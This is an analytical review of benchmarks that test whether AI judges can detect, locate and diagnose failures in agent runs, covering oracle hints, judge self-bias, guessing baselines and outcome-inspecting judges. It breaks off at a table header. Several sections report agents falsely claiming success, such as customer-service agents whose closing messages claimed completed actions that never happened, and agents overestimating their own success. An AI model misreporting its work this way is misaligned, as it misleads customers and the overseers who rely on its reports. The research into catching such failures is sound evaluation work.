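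Dropping runs shows where a model first goes wrong, but not how it would have done afterwards. *Artifact-to-Capability* (Ban, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule to test whether agents turn experience into skill at Gomoku, a board game won by getting five stones in a row. The researchers check five properties in order and stop at the first that fails. One agent had learned to build strong positions but completed none of the 20 wins available to it in one move. It failed at the fourth property, so the researchers did not judge whether later versions of it would improve. BenchTrace's separate scores provide this missing information, because they include diagnoses of failures that the model could not have found by itself.

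### What the oracle input gives away

A model given the hint "the agent performed poorly in steps 20 to 29" already has the answers to the first two questions, whether the agent failed and where, and can ignore most of a 110-step record. Its diagnosis score therefore measures how well it diagnoses a failure after being shown where to look. A developer who wants a model to review new runs can't provide this hint without first finding the failure some other way.

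The range may also reveal part of the diagnosis. In Jericho, a one-step range points to a system or operation failure, while a range that continues to the end of the run suggests an unexplored direction. The model does not see the labelling rules, but it could still guess that a 60-step failure is unlikely to be one malformed command.

Even the end-to-end score may reflect some of this help. The judge's instructions are written as if the model's diagnosis and the reference cover the same steps, which suggests that the model is always given the true range to diagnose. If so, a model that located a failure only roughly would still receive its exact boundaries before explaining it.

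*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested how much such hints help agents repair errors, rather than explain them. Agents took over computer tasks that already contained an error. Across six models, they recovered in 102 cases without help and in 145 when told that there was an error. Adding the error's location made a larger difference, raising the number to 226.

The precision of the hint also matters. In *You Cannot Fix What You Cannot Find!*, Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues (2018) tested a program that repairs software bugs automatically. It correctly fixed 18 of 395 bugs when it had to find the faults itself, 22 when it was given the right file, 23 when it was given the right method within the file, and 36 when it was given the exact lines. They warned that comparisons between repair tools are misleading if only some tools receive such information. The same caution applies to comparing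 a BenchTrace diagnosis score with the score of a judge that had to search the whole run.

Code-repair systems often fail even when they are told where the fault is. *Beyond Localization* (2026) gave three newer systems the true location of the fault on a set of 300 software problems. All three improved, but each still solved fewer than half of the problems.

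## What BenchTrace's scores show and do not show

Huang, Cheng and colleagues gave BenchTrace's reflection test to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B, both from April 2025. Each model recognised in about 94% to 95% of runs that the agent could have done better, but passed all three of the test's questions in fewer than 30% of runs.

| Measure | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
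| Detection: accuracy | 0.949 | 0.941 |
| Localisation: similarity | 0.460 | 0.569 |
| Localisation: recall | 0.487 | 0.542 |
| Diagnosis: failure-mode accuracy | 0.451 | 0.558 |
| Diagnosis: word overlap with the reference | 0.339 | 0.330 |
| Diagnosis: judged explanation | 0.597 | 0.754 |
| End-to-end score | below 30% | below 30% |

The two localisation scores average the Jaccard overlap in different ways. Similarity compares each range the model named with the closest labelled failure, so it falls when the model names irrelevant steps. Recall compares each labelled failure with the closest range the model named, so it falls when the model misses failures. If the labelled failures occupy steps 10–19 and 40–49, a model that names only steps 10–19 has a similarity of 1 and a recall of 0.5. If it also names steps 40–49 and 80–89, its similarity is 0.67 and its recall is 1.

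The results vary greatly between long games and short planning tasks. In the table below, each cell gives Qwen3-32B's score first and GPT-4.1's second.

| Environment | Average steps | Detection | Localisation similarity | Judged explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jericho | 95.8 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.356 / 0.492 | 0.669 / 0.742 |
| BabyAI | 106.8 | 0.962 / 0.904 | 0.300 / 0.411 | 0.709 / 0.774 |
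| Bundled web shopping | 6.0 | 0.997 / 1.000 | 0.606 / 0.831 | 0.522 / 0.811 |
| Group travel planning | 6.5 | 0.604 / 0.660 | 0.774 / 0.952 | 0.129 / 0.289 |

Huang, Cheng and colleagues conclude that detection is easy and that diagnosis is the main bottleneck. They consider wrong localisation less common but "more insidious", because a model that picks an unimportant part of the run will explain the wrong failure and may mislead the agent. This is plausible, but the reflection test does not measure this effect, because the diagnosis question always supplies the true range.

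BenchTrace also suggests that short runs are easier to search but harder to explain, because each step contains more information. The travel planning results and Qwen3-32B's web shopping results fit this explanation, but GPT-4.1's do not, since it gave its best explanations on web shopping.

### Detection without clean runs

The collection has no clean runs, so answering "yes" every time would score 100%. Both models scored slightly below that. Neither made an error on Jericho, where the prompt includes the final score, which reveals the answer.

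Failures are harder to detect in travel planning because the agents came close to succeeding. Before the researchers filtered the runs, agents completed an average of 94.9% of each travel task, compared with 23.5% of each Jericho game. Qwen3-32B missed the failure in about 36 of the 91 travel runs. Travel planning makes up only 5% of all runs but more than a third of the model's roughly 93 misses. If the labels are right, both models therefore often overlook small failures in otherwise good work.

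BenchTrace's scores do not include the rate of false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs fail and that two models each flag 94 of them. Both models would have the same detection score on BenchTrace, however many of the 900 clean runs they also flag. If the first flags 5% of the clean runs, it raises 45 false alarms, and about two thirds of its warnings are correct. If the second flags half of them, it raises 450, and only about one in six of its warnings is correct.

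Clean runs would have been easy to find in travel planning, where agents fully solved many of the tasks. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a test of fault-finding in agent systems, includes fault-free runs as controls. Controls for BenchTrace would need to be chosen carefully, because a successful run with unnecessary steps still has room for improvement.

### Is diagnosis the bottleneck?

Diagnosis looks easier than localisation when the two are scored separately. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.754 for its explanations and 0.569 for localisation similarity, and Qwen3-32B shows the same pattern. But Huang, Cheng and colleagues base their claim on the end-to-end results, where more runs dropped out at diagnosis than at localisation. The two results are compatible because the separate diagnosis test gives the model the true range as a hint, and the two methods apply different standards.

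One difference is partial credit, which raises the average but does not count in the end-to-end test. The same average can therefore go with very different pass rates. GPT-4.1's average of 0.754 could mean that as few as 51% of its explanations were fully right, if all the others were partly right, or as many as 75%, if none were.

| Model | Average | Fully right | At least partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
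| Qwen3-32B | 0.597 | 19% to 60% | 60% to 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.754 | 51% to 75% | 75% to 100% |

Whether diagnosis looks harder than localisation also depends on how diagnosis is measured. Failure-mode accuracy is about 0.01 below localisation similarity for both models, which would make the two tasks look equally hard. Word overlap would make diagnosis look much harder, but it is a poor measure because it penalises correct explanations that use different words. Word overlap puts GPT-4.1 slightly behind Qwen3-32B, although the judge rated GPT-4.1's explanations much higher.

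The threshold for localisation matters in the same way. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 could let more runs pass localisation and then fail at diagnosis, while raising it to 0.8 would make more runs fail at localisation, before reaching diagnosis. CUADebug, the test on desktop-computer runs, shows this dependence more clearly because Zhang and colleagues count both exact matches and answers within two steps of the label.

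The scores are also hard to interpret because most runs contain several failures. BenchTrace has 4,391 core failures in 1,821 runs, an average of 2.4 per run. Web shopping runs average 4.2, so the limit of three in the Jericho annotation instructions cannot have applied to them. The end-to-end test requires sufficient overlap with "the ground-truth step range", in the singular, so it is unclear how the test treats a run with more than one range. Extra failures make a run easier to pass if one match is enough, but harder if the model has to locate and explain them all. For example, a model with an independent 75% chance of explaining each failure correctly would explain both failures in 56% of two-failure runs and all four in 32% of four-failure runs.

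Such an effect may be present in GPT-4.1's results. Suppose that 94% of runs pass detection and 28% pass all three questions. If diagnosis causes more than half of the losses in between, over 61% of runs must pass localisation, and fewer than 46% of those can pass diagnosis. That share would be under one half for any end-to-end score below 30%. Yet GPT-4.1 explained at least 51% of failures fully correctly when the questions stood alone. The difference could arise if the scoring rule requires several correct explanations per run, or if failures that are easy to locate tend to be hard to explain, as in travel planning. The claim about the bottleneck may also hold only for the two models taken together.

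Another count in the same study gives the opposite result. When Huang, Cheng and colleagues examined whether reflections help agents avoid wrong individual actions, 3,302 cases passed detection, 745 of those also passed localisation, and 363 passed diagnosis as well. So 2,557 cases failed at localisation and 382 at diagnosis. Wrong actions often occupy a single step, which makes localisation especially demanding in this count.

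The environments also differ too much for one average to identify a general bottleneck. If all six counted equally, the amount by which GPT-4.1's diagnosis score exceeds its localisation score would shrink from 0.185 to 0.065, and Qwen3-32B's gap would shrink from 0.137 to 0.051. Most of that change comes from travel planning, the smallest environment, where diagnosis is clearly the weaker skill. In BabyAI, localisation appears to be harder, although the hint about the true range makes the comparison unequal.

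### What guessing would score

Huang, Cheng and colleagues give no random-guessing baseline for localisation, and this baseline would differ greatly between environments. A random guess at a one-step failure would be right about 1% of the time in a 96-step Jericho run and about 17% of the time in a six-step web-shopping run.

Qwen3-32B may have located failures little better than chance, depending on how the failures were distributed across steps. It scored 0.606 on similarity and 0.496 on recall. Suppose a six-step shopping run has four one-step failures, each in a different step. If a reviewer names three steps at random, each named step has a two-thirds chance of being faulty, so the expected similarity is 0.67. Each failure has an even chance of being in one of the named steps, so the expected recall is 0.50. If two of the four failures shared a step, guessing would score 0.50 on average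 on both measures.

GPT-4.1's similarity of 0.831 on web shopping is well above these baselines. Its recall of 0.653 is also better than it looks, because even a perfect reviewer with three guesses could reach only 0.75 when there are four failures in separate steps. The limit on guesses therefore lowers recall on web shopping, the environment where random guesses do best.

A model can also pick the right failure mode by chance. Travel planning has only four modes, so picking one at random would be right 25% of the time. Qwen3-32B was right 24.8% of the time and GPT-4.1 37.2%. Always choosing the most common mode might do better than random guessing or Qwen3-32B. In ScienceWorld, which has 15 modes, random guessing would score about 7%, and the models scored 52.2% and 69.5%.

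Other evaluations show how much a baseline can change the interpretation of a score. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, small Qwen models identified the type of fault in only 13.6% to 19.2% of cases, a poor result that is even less impressive given that guessing would be expected to score 9%. The models located the fault in 20–31% of cases when they could name one component, and in 27–45% when they could name three. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judge models with reference labels on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. Raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, matched 84.9% of the labels but had a kappa of 0.511.

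These corrections don't transfer directly to BenchTrace, which has different questions and labels. But they show that we can't safely assume a similarity of 0.6 is the same achievement in a six-step run as in a 96-step one.

### The same model as annotator and judge

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the two models that revised BenchTrace's labels, and it also graded the explanations. Neither of the models tested was a Claude model, so Sonnet did not grade its own answers.

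That problem would arise if someone tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions and found that every judge favoured its own. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Such favouritism may not occur on every task. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found none in the one model that judged its own summaries, though the test could have missed a small effect.

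The existing scores have a different weakness because the judge cannot check whether the reference diagnosis is right. It receives that diagnosis, the model's explanation and the step numbers, but not the run itself. If the reference for the refund run wrongly gave an arithmetic mistake as the cause, a model that correctly identified the outdated policy would probably get no points.

If both annotating models made the same error, the human experts could have missed it too. Dietz (2026) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that people who see a model's answer before forming their own opinion tend to accept it, even when it is wrong. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026), which also builds a collection of labelled agent failures, warns that a model drafting labels and a single reviewer may share the same assumptions. It therefore uses four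 roles and keeps only the cases that two adversarial reviewers accept.

Reference labels from a model can also limit the scores of better models. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) repeats Ian Soboroff's warning that when a model writes the answers treated as correct, no system can be measured as better than that model. On BenchTrace, a reviewer would lose points for noticing a cause that both annotators had missed.

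They also show how misleading scores can be when a system uses the same evaluator that grades it. They re-sorted search systems' results with the language-model method that later graded them. Twelve systems then scored above 0.95 with that method but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human assessors. A diagnostic tool that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check its explanations could gain an unfair advantage on BenchTrace in the same way.

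Training on BenchTrace's labels might create a similar advantage. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then used the three source models as judges. The judges mostly favoured the models trained on their own answers, though there was almost no such bias in the comparison between GPT-4o and Llama. A model trained on BenchTrace's reference diagnoses could learn to write in a way that Claude scores higher without getting better at finding causes.

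It is unclear whether the overlap raised or lowered the published scores. Human grading of a sample of explanations would help answer this. Huang, Cheng and colleagues report a check of this kind for their automatic measure of failure avoidance, but not for the diagnosis scores.

### What holds for these models and for newer ones

GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B are several generations old, and no BenchTrace scores appear to have been published for models from 2026. When Ban and colleagues discussed the benchmark in November 2026, they still cited only the original two models.

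Newer models have improved greatly on at least one related task. *RCA Bench*, a test by the monitoring-software company Edge Delta, measures how well models find the root causes of software problems. Qwen3-32B scores 0.356, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (BenchTrace's annotator and judge) scores 0.917, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both score 1.000. Models in this test investigate with a command line instead of reading an agent's run, so the scores do not predict results on BenchTrace, but they make it likely that the end-to-end figure of under 30% is out of date for the best models.

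The comparison between the two older models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, is more reliable than the absolute scores because both were scored against the same labels by the same judge. The judge rated GPT-4.1's explanations higher in all six environments. Style might have influenced those ratings, but GPT-4.1 also chose the right failure mode more often in all six, which is measured without a judge.

The evidence that localisation and diagnosis are separate skills also withstands most of the objections. In travel planning, GPT-4.1 could find a failure without understanding it, with a localisation similarity of 0.952 but a score of only 0.289 for its explanations. In BabyAI, its localisation similarity was 0.411, but its explanations scored 0.774 once it was given the true range, so it could often explain a failure that it would not have found. If diagnosis were simply marked more strictly than localisation,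 it should have scored lower than localisation in both environments.

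## Can models tell failed runs from successful ones?

BenchTrace cannot test whether models can tell failed runs from successful ones, because its collection has no successful runs. A fair test includes both and determines which runs succeeded without relying on the record of the run, usually with a program that checks the final state of a database or a set of files. In such tests, models that only read the record have been poor at catching agents that wrongly report success. Models that can also inspect the result do better.

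### False success in customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 tau2-bench runs by agents from eight model families. In tau2-bench, agents deal with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program checked whether each run ended in the state that the task required, and 1,730 runs failed. In 616 of these, the agent's last message claimed that it had done what the customer wanted. In 753, the agent admitted that it could not, or handed the customer to a person. The remaining 361 were ambiguous.

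False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 but 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before it acts. It tended to reason that an action must have worked instead of checking. Across settings, the share was 45% for the airline, 47% for the shop and only 3% for the telecoms company, where the simulated customer could check the result too. This might be a reason to let someone other than the agent see the outcome, but the 3% comes from 15 runs in a single setting that also differed in other ways.

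The label "false success" can include failed runs in which the agent did what it claimed. Advani searched the last message of each failed run for phrases such as "has been processed", but did not check whether the claimed action had taken place. The refund run, in which the agent did send the customer $96, would get the same label as a run in which the agent paid nothing. A person who read 200 of the failed runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

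Five models then judged whether the agent had completed the task in 295 of the runs and rated their confidence, under five prompts. One prompt showed the full record, one left out the agent's last message, one added a checklist, one removed everything the agent had said, and one asked the model to go through the run turn by turn. The AUROC figures below measure how well each model separated false successes from real ones.

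| Judge | Full record | Last message removed | Best of the five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.538 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.573 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.554 |

Most of these scores are close to chance. Advani also gave three of the judges the official task specification, which lists the actions the agent should have taken. The best score was still only 0.632, although the judges should have needed only to compare that list with the agent's actions. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and most were weaker than the agents they were judging, so the scores are weak evidence of how a model from late 2026 would perform.

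### Do confident words mislead the judges?

In Advani's explanation, judges treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent finished the job. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated failure 0.27 to 0.36 less likely when a run ended with a claim of completion than when it ended with an admission of failure. This gap is not in itself a mistake, because an agent's statement that it could not process a refund is good evidence that it did not.

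A small experiment tests the explanation more directly. GPT-4o rewrote only the last message of 50 honest failures so that it claimed success. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases. A false claim of success can therefore mislead a judge, but in about three quarters of these cases it did not. Removing the last message also improved the scores of four of the five judges, but raised none of them above 0.64. The judges must have been missing something else in these runs, perhaps the company policy that made an apparently normal action wrong.

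Simple classifiers did much better than the judges on the same kind of data. They count words and pairs of words, give more weight to the rarer ones, and learn from labelled runs which of them go with false success. On tasks absent from the training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. The classifiers learned from thousands of labelled examples, whereas the judges had none, and much of what the classifiers learned applied only to the setting they were trained on. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on shop runs, or the reverse, reached 0.71 at best. Adding 100 labelled runs of each kind from the new setting brought the simplest classifier back to 0.83.

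There is also a risk that the labels are circular. A run counts as a false success only if its last message contains a claim of completion, while a successful run enters the comparison whatever its last message says. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising the claim and learn nothing about failure. Advani ran three checks:

- Hiding the 30 most useful words and phrases lowered the AUROC by only 0.001.
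- Training on everything except the last message gave 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the last message alone.
- A second benchmark, AppWorld, supplied labels that do not depend on the agent's wording.

The first two checks make it unlikely that the classifier simply copied the label. But the first, and apparently the second, allowed runs of the same task in both the training and test data, so the classifier could also have learned which tasks agents usually fail.

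In AppWorld, agents handle email, payments and shopping by calling programs, and record "success" or "fail" in a database when they stop. The classifier saw only the sequence of calls and reached 0.95, while the best of three judges reached 0.54. Advani suggests that these judges took long, complex sequences as a sign of completion. On the easiest tasks, however, runs falsely recorded as successes averaged 23 calls, while those correctly recorded as failures averaged 37, so judges that favored long sequences should have rated the false successes lower.

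The AppWorld comparison also does not measure detection, because every run in it had failed. The two groups differ only in whether the agent admitted failure. A judge that correctly answered "not completed" for all 200 runs, with equal confidence, would score exactly 0.5. The classifier's score of 0.95 shows that an agent's calls can be used to predict what it will claim at the end.

### Agents' estimates of their own success

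In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a run had succeeded, rather than the yes or no that an agent gives in its closing message. Agents attempted 100 difficult software repairs from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. A second agent built on the same model then read each proposed repair and estimated the chance that it was correct. The second agent could explore the code but could not run the tests. With Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77%, but only 22% of the repairs were correct, a gap of 55 percentage points. The other two models were overconfident by 34 and 39 points.

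In a second version, the prompt told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate:

| Model | Actual success | Overconfidence, ordinary review | Overconfidence, looking for bugs | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 39 points | 26 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 55 points | 40 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 34 points | 20 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

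Looking for bugs can help by lowering a model's estimates for bad repairs in particular, or by lowering all its estimates, which reduces overconfidence but doesn't make the model better at picking out bad repairs. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on correct repairs and 12 on wrong ones, so only its general level of confidence changed. Claude's fell by 8 points on correct repairs and 16 on wrong ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. Claude and Gemini seem to have found real faults, although with 100 tasks the difference between correct and wrong repairs is not statistically significant for either model.

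In one case, looking for bugs helped a reviewer spot a wrong repair. The repair added a missing identifier to the list of fields that a library catalogue fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct, on the grounds that it matched the surrounding code. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the new field, and gave it a 25% chance.

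The reviewers showed no sign of benefiting from seeing the finished work. When the same models estimated their chances of success from the task description and the existing code alone, their AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini, slightly higher than after the ordinary review. The differences are well within the range of chance, but having a finished repair to inspect should have made the judgement easier.

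In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), ten models attempted 499 software repairs from an easier benchmark and estimated their chance of eventual success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others.

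Kaddour and colleagues instead found that confidence fell during a run. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its true success rate. The drop was hardly more useful for telling failed runs from successful ones, since estimates fell by similar amounts on both. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so it remains unclear why confidence rose in one and fell in the other.

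Barkan and colleagues also tested whether experience of failure corrects models' estimates of their chances of success. Each model received nine consecutive offers of programming work, which it could accept or decline. A success earned a dollar and a failure cost a dollar, and the researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Every model was still overconfident after nine offers. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the work and began to make a profit, but GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly as much as before and roughly broke even. All the models made reasonable choices given their own overconfident estimates.

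A model's confidence can be useful even when it is too high on every task, as long as it is higher on the tasks the model gets right. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved only nine. The estimates still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model resolved three of the eight conjectures to which it had given 80% to 89%, and two of the 42 to which it had given 50% to 59%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that agents' stated confidence can rank runs but does not work as a probability. More reasoning may not reduce overconfidence. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), the amount of reasoning had almost no effect on how far agents overestimated their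 scores on long specialised tasks.

The best result comes from web research. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five open-weight models answered hard questions by searching the web and stated their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. One possible reason is that a research question contains clues that the agent can compare with its answer, whereas the reviewers of software repairs could not run the tests.

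Halfway through a run, the AUROC was no higher than 0.60. Agents often switch from one line of search to another, so their confidence at that point may concern an approach that they later abandon. One agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 85% when it opened the right man's biography and to 95% at the end. Stopping the run at 55% would have prevented the agent from reaching the correct answer.

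### What an alarm is worth when failures are rare

AUROC has a practical limitation, which is that it ignores how common failures are. Suppose that 5% of an agent's runs fail and that a detector is right 90% of the time on both kinds of run. For 1,000 runs, the result is:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Successful runs | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms (32%) are correct. If half of the runs had failed, 90% of the same detector's alarms would have been correct. To reach 83% when only 5% of runs fail, the detector would have to flag 1% of successful runs instead of 10%.

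In Advani's comparison, each method flags 10% of runs for human review, and the classifier finds 72% of the false successes while the best judge finds 13%. However, the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes. The classifier still has the better AUROC, but this comparison doesn't show that it finds several times as many false successes for the same amount of human work. On a realistic mix of runs, half of the classifier's alarms were false.

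Benchmarks for judges usually contain a far higher share of failures than an agent in service would produce. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 931 smartphone runs, 47% of which human annotators had marked as failures. Gemini 3 Flash, given up to 48 screenshots per run, agreed with the annotators on 90.9% of runs. That is far better than any result in Advani's study, probably in part because a screenshot often shows the outcome itself. But if the judge's error rate were the same on failed and successful runs, it would perform much like the detector in the table, and about two thirds of its alarms would be false when only 5% of runs failed.

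A judge's false alarms can be mistaken for successful detection. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in correct customer-support runs and showed a 14-billion-parameter judge only the request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault, the judge flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs. These faults had not changed the reply, so the judge's input was the same as for the clean versions and it could not have been detecting the faults. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting a judge's flag rate on the clean originals from its flag rate on the faulty copies.

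When the same model saw the whole run and was told to check each step, it caught every one of these faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs. It was much worse at checking the reply. Mohammadi inserted four invented promises, and the model caught one every time but the other three only once in 42 attempts. Planted faults in a scripted help desk are simpler than natural ones, so the model will not score perfectly on ordinary runs. The missed promises are more worrying, because false statements to the customer are what a judge of false success needs to notice.

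### Judges that inspect the result

Several groups have let judges check the outcome of an agent's actions directly, as a person might check an account to see whether a refund had gone through. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without such access on 516 labelled results from web searches, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, it replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state and let the judge explore it with tools. Access raised GPT-5-mini's F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3.

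Access helped most on tasks where the record shows the least. It raised GPT-5-mini's score by 31 points on presentations, where a judge has to see the slide, and by 2 points on databases. Access did not make up for every difference between models, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without it, which is higher than GPT-5-mini scored with it. These scores are not high, because a judge that calls every run a success gets an F1 of 67 if half of the runs are successful.

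*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge that distinguishes what an agent claims from what can be observed. The judge first explores the device to learn where an application stores its data, then lists what must be true if the agent completed the task. It accepts a requirement as met only if it has an observation made after the agent acted, such as the contents of a saved file. It can use the agent's own report to decide where to look, but not as proof. If the evidence is insufficient, the judge abstains. The table compares this judge with one that only views screenshots. Both run on Gemini 3 Flash, and each benchmark's official checking program determines whether a run succeeded.

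| Environment | Failed runs passed, screenshots only | Failed runs passed, with inspection | Accuracy, screenshots only | Accuracy, with inspection | Runs decided, with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone | 15.4% | 7.7% | 78.4% | 90.5% | 82% |
| Desktop computer | 27.9% | 13.9% | 73.4% | 79.5% | 78% |
| Scientific software | 24.8% | 5.4% | 71.6% | 86.4% | 70% |

The judge also rejected about 80% of false reports of completion. Some of the improvement comes from abstentions, which the figures count as verdicts of failure. The judge abstained on 18% to 30% of runs. When it decided, it was right 89% to 95% of the time. An operator would still need someone to deal with the undecided runs.

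A model can write a program to check results instead of inspecting each one itself. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model GLM-5.2 the task and the starting state, and had it write a checker before any agent attempted the task. On tau2-bench, the source of Advani's customer-service runs, the checkers' verdicts agreed with the official ones at a kappa of 0.79. Agreement depended heavily on the instructions and tools around the model, which reached only 0.16 to 0.73 in seven other set-ups. Many of the test cases were artificial, such as a run with its last database change removed, and are probably easier to judge than real failures.

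Veritas has a rule that the final state overrides the conversation when both bear on a requirement. In one run, the customer's date of birth appeared in the conversation, and a checker written without this rule concluded that the agent had verified the customer's identity. The database contained no record of an identity check, so the Veritas checker rejected the run.

These checkers tend to reject correct work, the opposite error from a judge that accepts a run because the agent sounds confident. On a set of command-line tasks, they accepted only 45% of the official reference solutions. Official checkers also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues note that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the software benchmark SWE-bench and flagged 61% for tests that might reject a valid solution. A year later, 26 of the 500 tasks that passed the review turned out to have tests that accepted wrong solutions.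 A judge is therefore occasionally marked wrong for correctly disagreeing with the official verdict.

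## Finding the step where a run went wrong

Researchers test whether models can also find the step where a run went wrong by having people mark the faulty step in each run and counting how often a model identifies the same step.

### The first benchmarks

In 2025, the headline scores on Who&When, the collection of failed runs by teams of agents, were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the decisive step. Zhang and colleagues got the first score by showing GPT-4o the whole record at once, and the second by showing it one step at a time until it reported an error. With the whole record, GPT-4o named the right step in only about 9% of runs, less than the roughly 12% expected from guessing.

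Both scores are averages across short runs of at most ten steps and longer runs of up to 130, and across trials with and without the correct answer to the task available to the judge. On the short runs, the step-by-step judge was right 25.5% of the time when it had the answer and 15.3% when it did not. Random guessing would have been right 19.1% of the time. On the long runs, the judge beat guessing in both conditions but was right less than 9% of the time.

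The better method also depended on how close an answer had to be to the labelled step. On the long runs, the step-by-step judge came within one step more often (14.7% against 12.1%), but the judge with the whole record came within five steps more often (43.1% against 33.6%). A developer who only needs to know which part of a run to read would do better with the whole-record method, which also processed about a fifth as much text. Unreliable answers can still be useful when combined. Zhang and colleagues added up the answers for all the long runs, and every method correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive mistakes.

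In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) set the harder task of listing every error in a run with its location and type. Their 148 runs contain 841 labelled errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a location accuracy of 55% on research questions and 24% on software repair. Its accuracy for location and type together was only 18% on research questions and 5% on software repair.

Newer models are much better at Who&When. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on about half of the runs. GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step in 52.4% of the short runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39.3% of the long ones (apparently 11 of 28). Zheng and colleagues' finding that larger models bring no consistent benefit holds only among the small models they tried, which scored 8% to 22% on the short runs,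 close to guessing.

### Traverse: runs with and without mistakes

Who&When contains only failed runs, so a judge can assume that each one contains a mistake. Traverse, which Rahman and colleagues released in September 2026, has 1,423 runs: 600 from software repair, 721 from computer use through a terminal, and 102 from bioinformatics. The annotators found no mistake in 538 of them, so the judge can't make that assumption and has to either name the first wrong step or answer that there is none.

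A step counts as an error in Traverse if it meets three conditions:

- The agent commits to a decision that changes something, rather than just reading.
- The decision is wrong on the evidence that the agent had at that point.
- It leads the task away from any path that could still solve it.

The third condition cannot be literally true of every labelled mistake, because agents sometimes recovered and solved the task. Two annotators labelled each run, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two (kappa) was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the mistake was.

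Rahman and colleagues often call the runs with a mistake "failed", but many of them solved the task. In the larger collection behind the benchmark, annotators marked a mistake in 44% of the software runs that solved the task and in 50% of those that did not. Knowing the outcome of a software run therefore barely helps predict whether annotators marked a mistake in it. It helps more in terminal work, where the corresponding shares were 23% and 57%.

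Roughly 43% of failed runs, 588 in all, have no single turning point. Rahman and colleagues describe them as failures that build up over several weak decisions. Every step in these runs is labeled "correct", so the benchmark's format treats them as clean. The published shares imply that about 14 of the 64 bioinformatics runs labeled clean had failed. A judge that noticed such a failure and blamed one of the weak decisions would be marked down for a false alarm.

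### How well six judges did

For runs that contain a mistake, the table gives the share in which each judge named the right step, a step within one of it, or a step within three.

| Judge | Software: exact | Within 1 | Within 3 | Terminal: exact | Within 1 | Within 3 |
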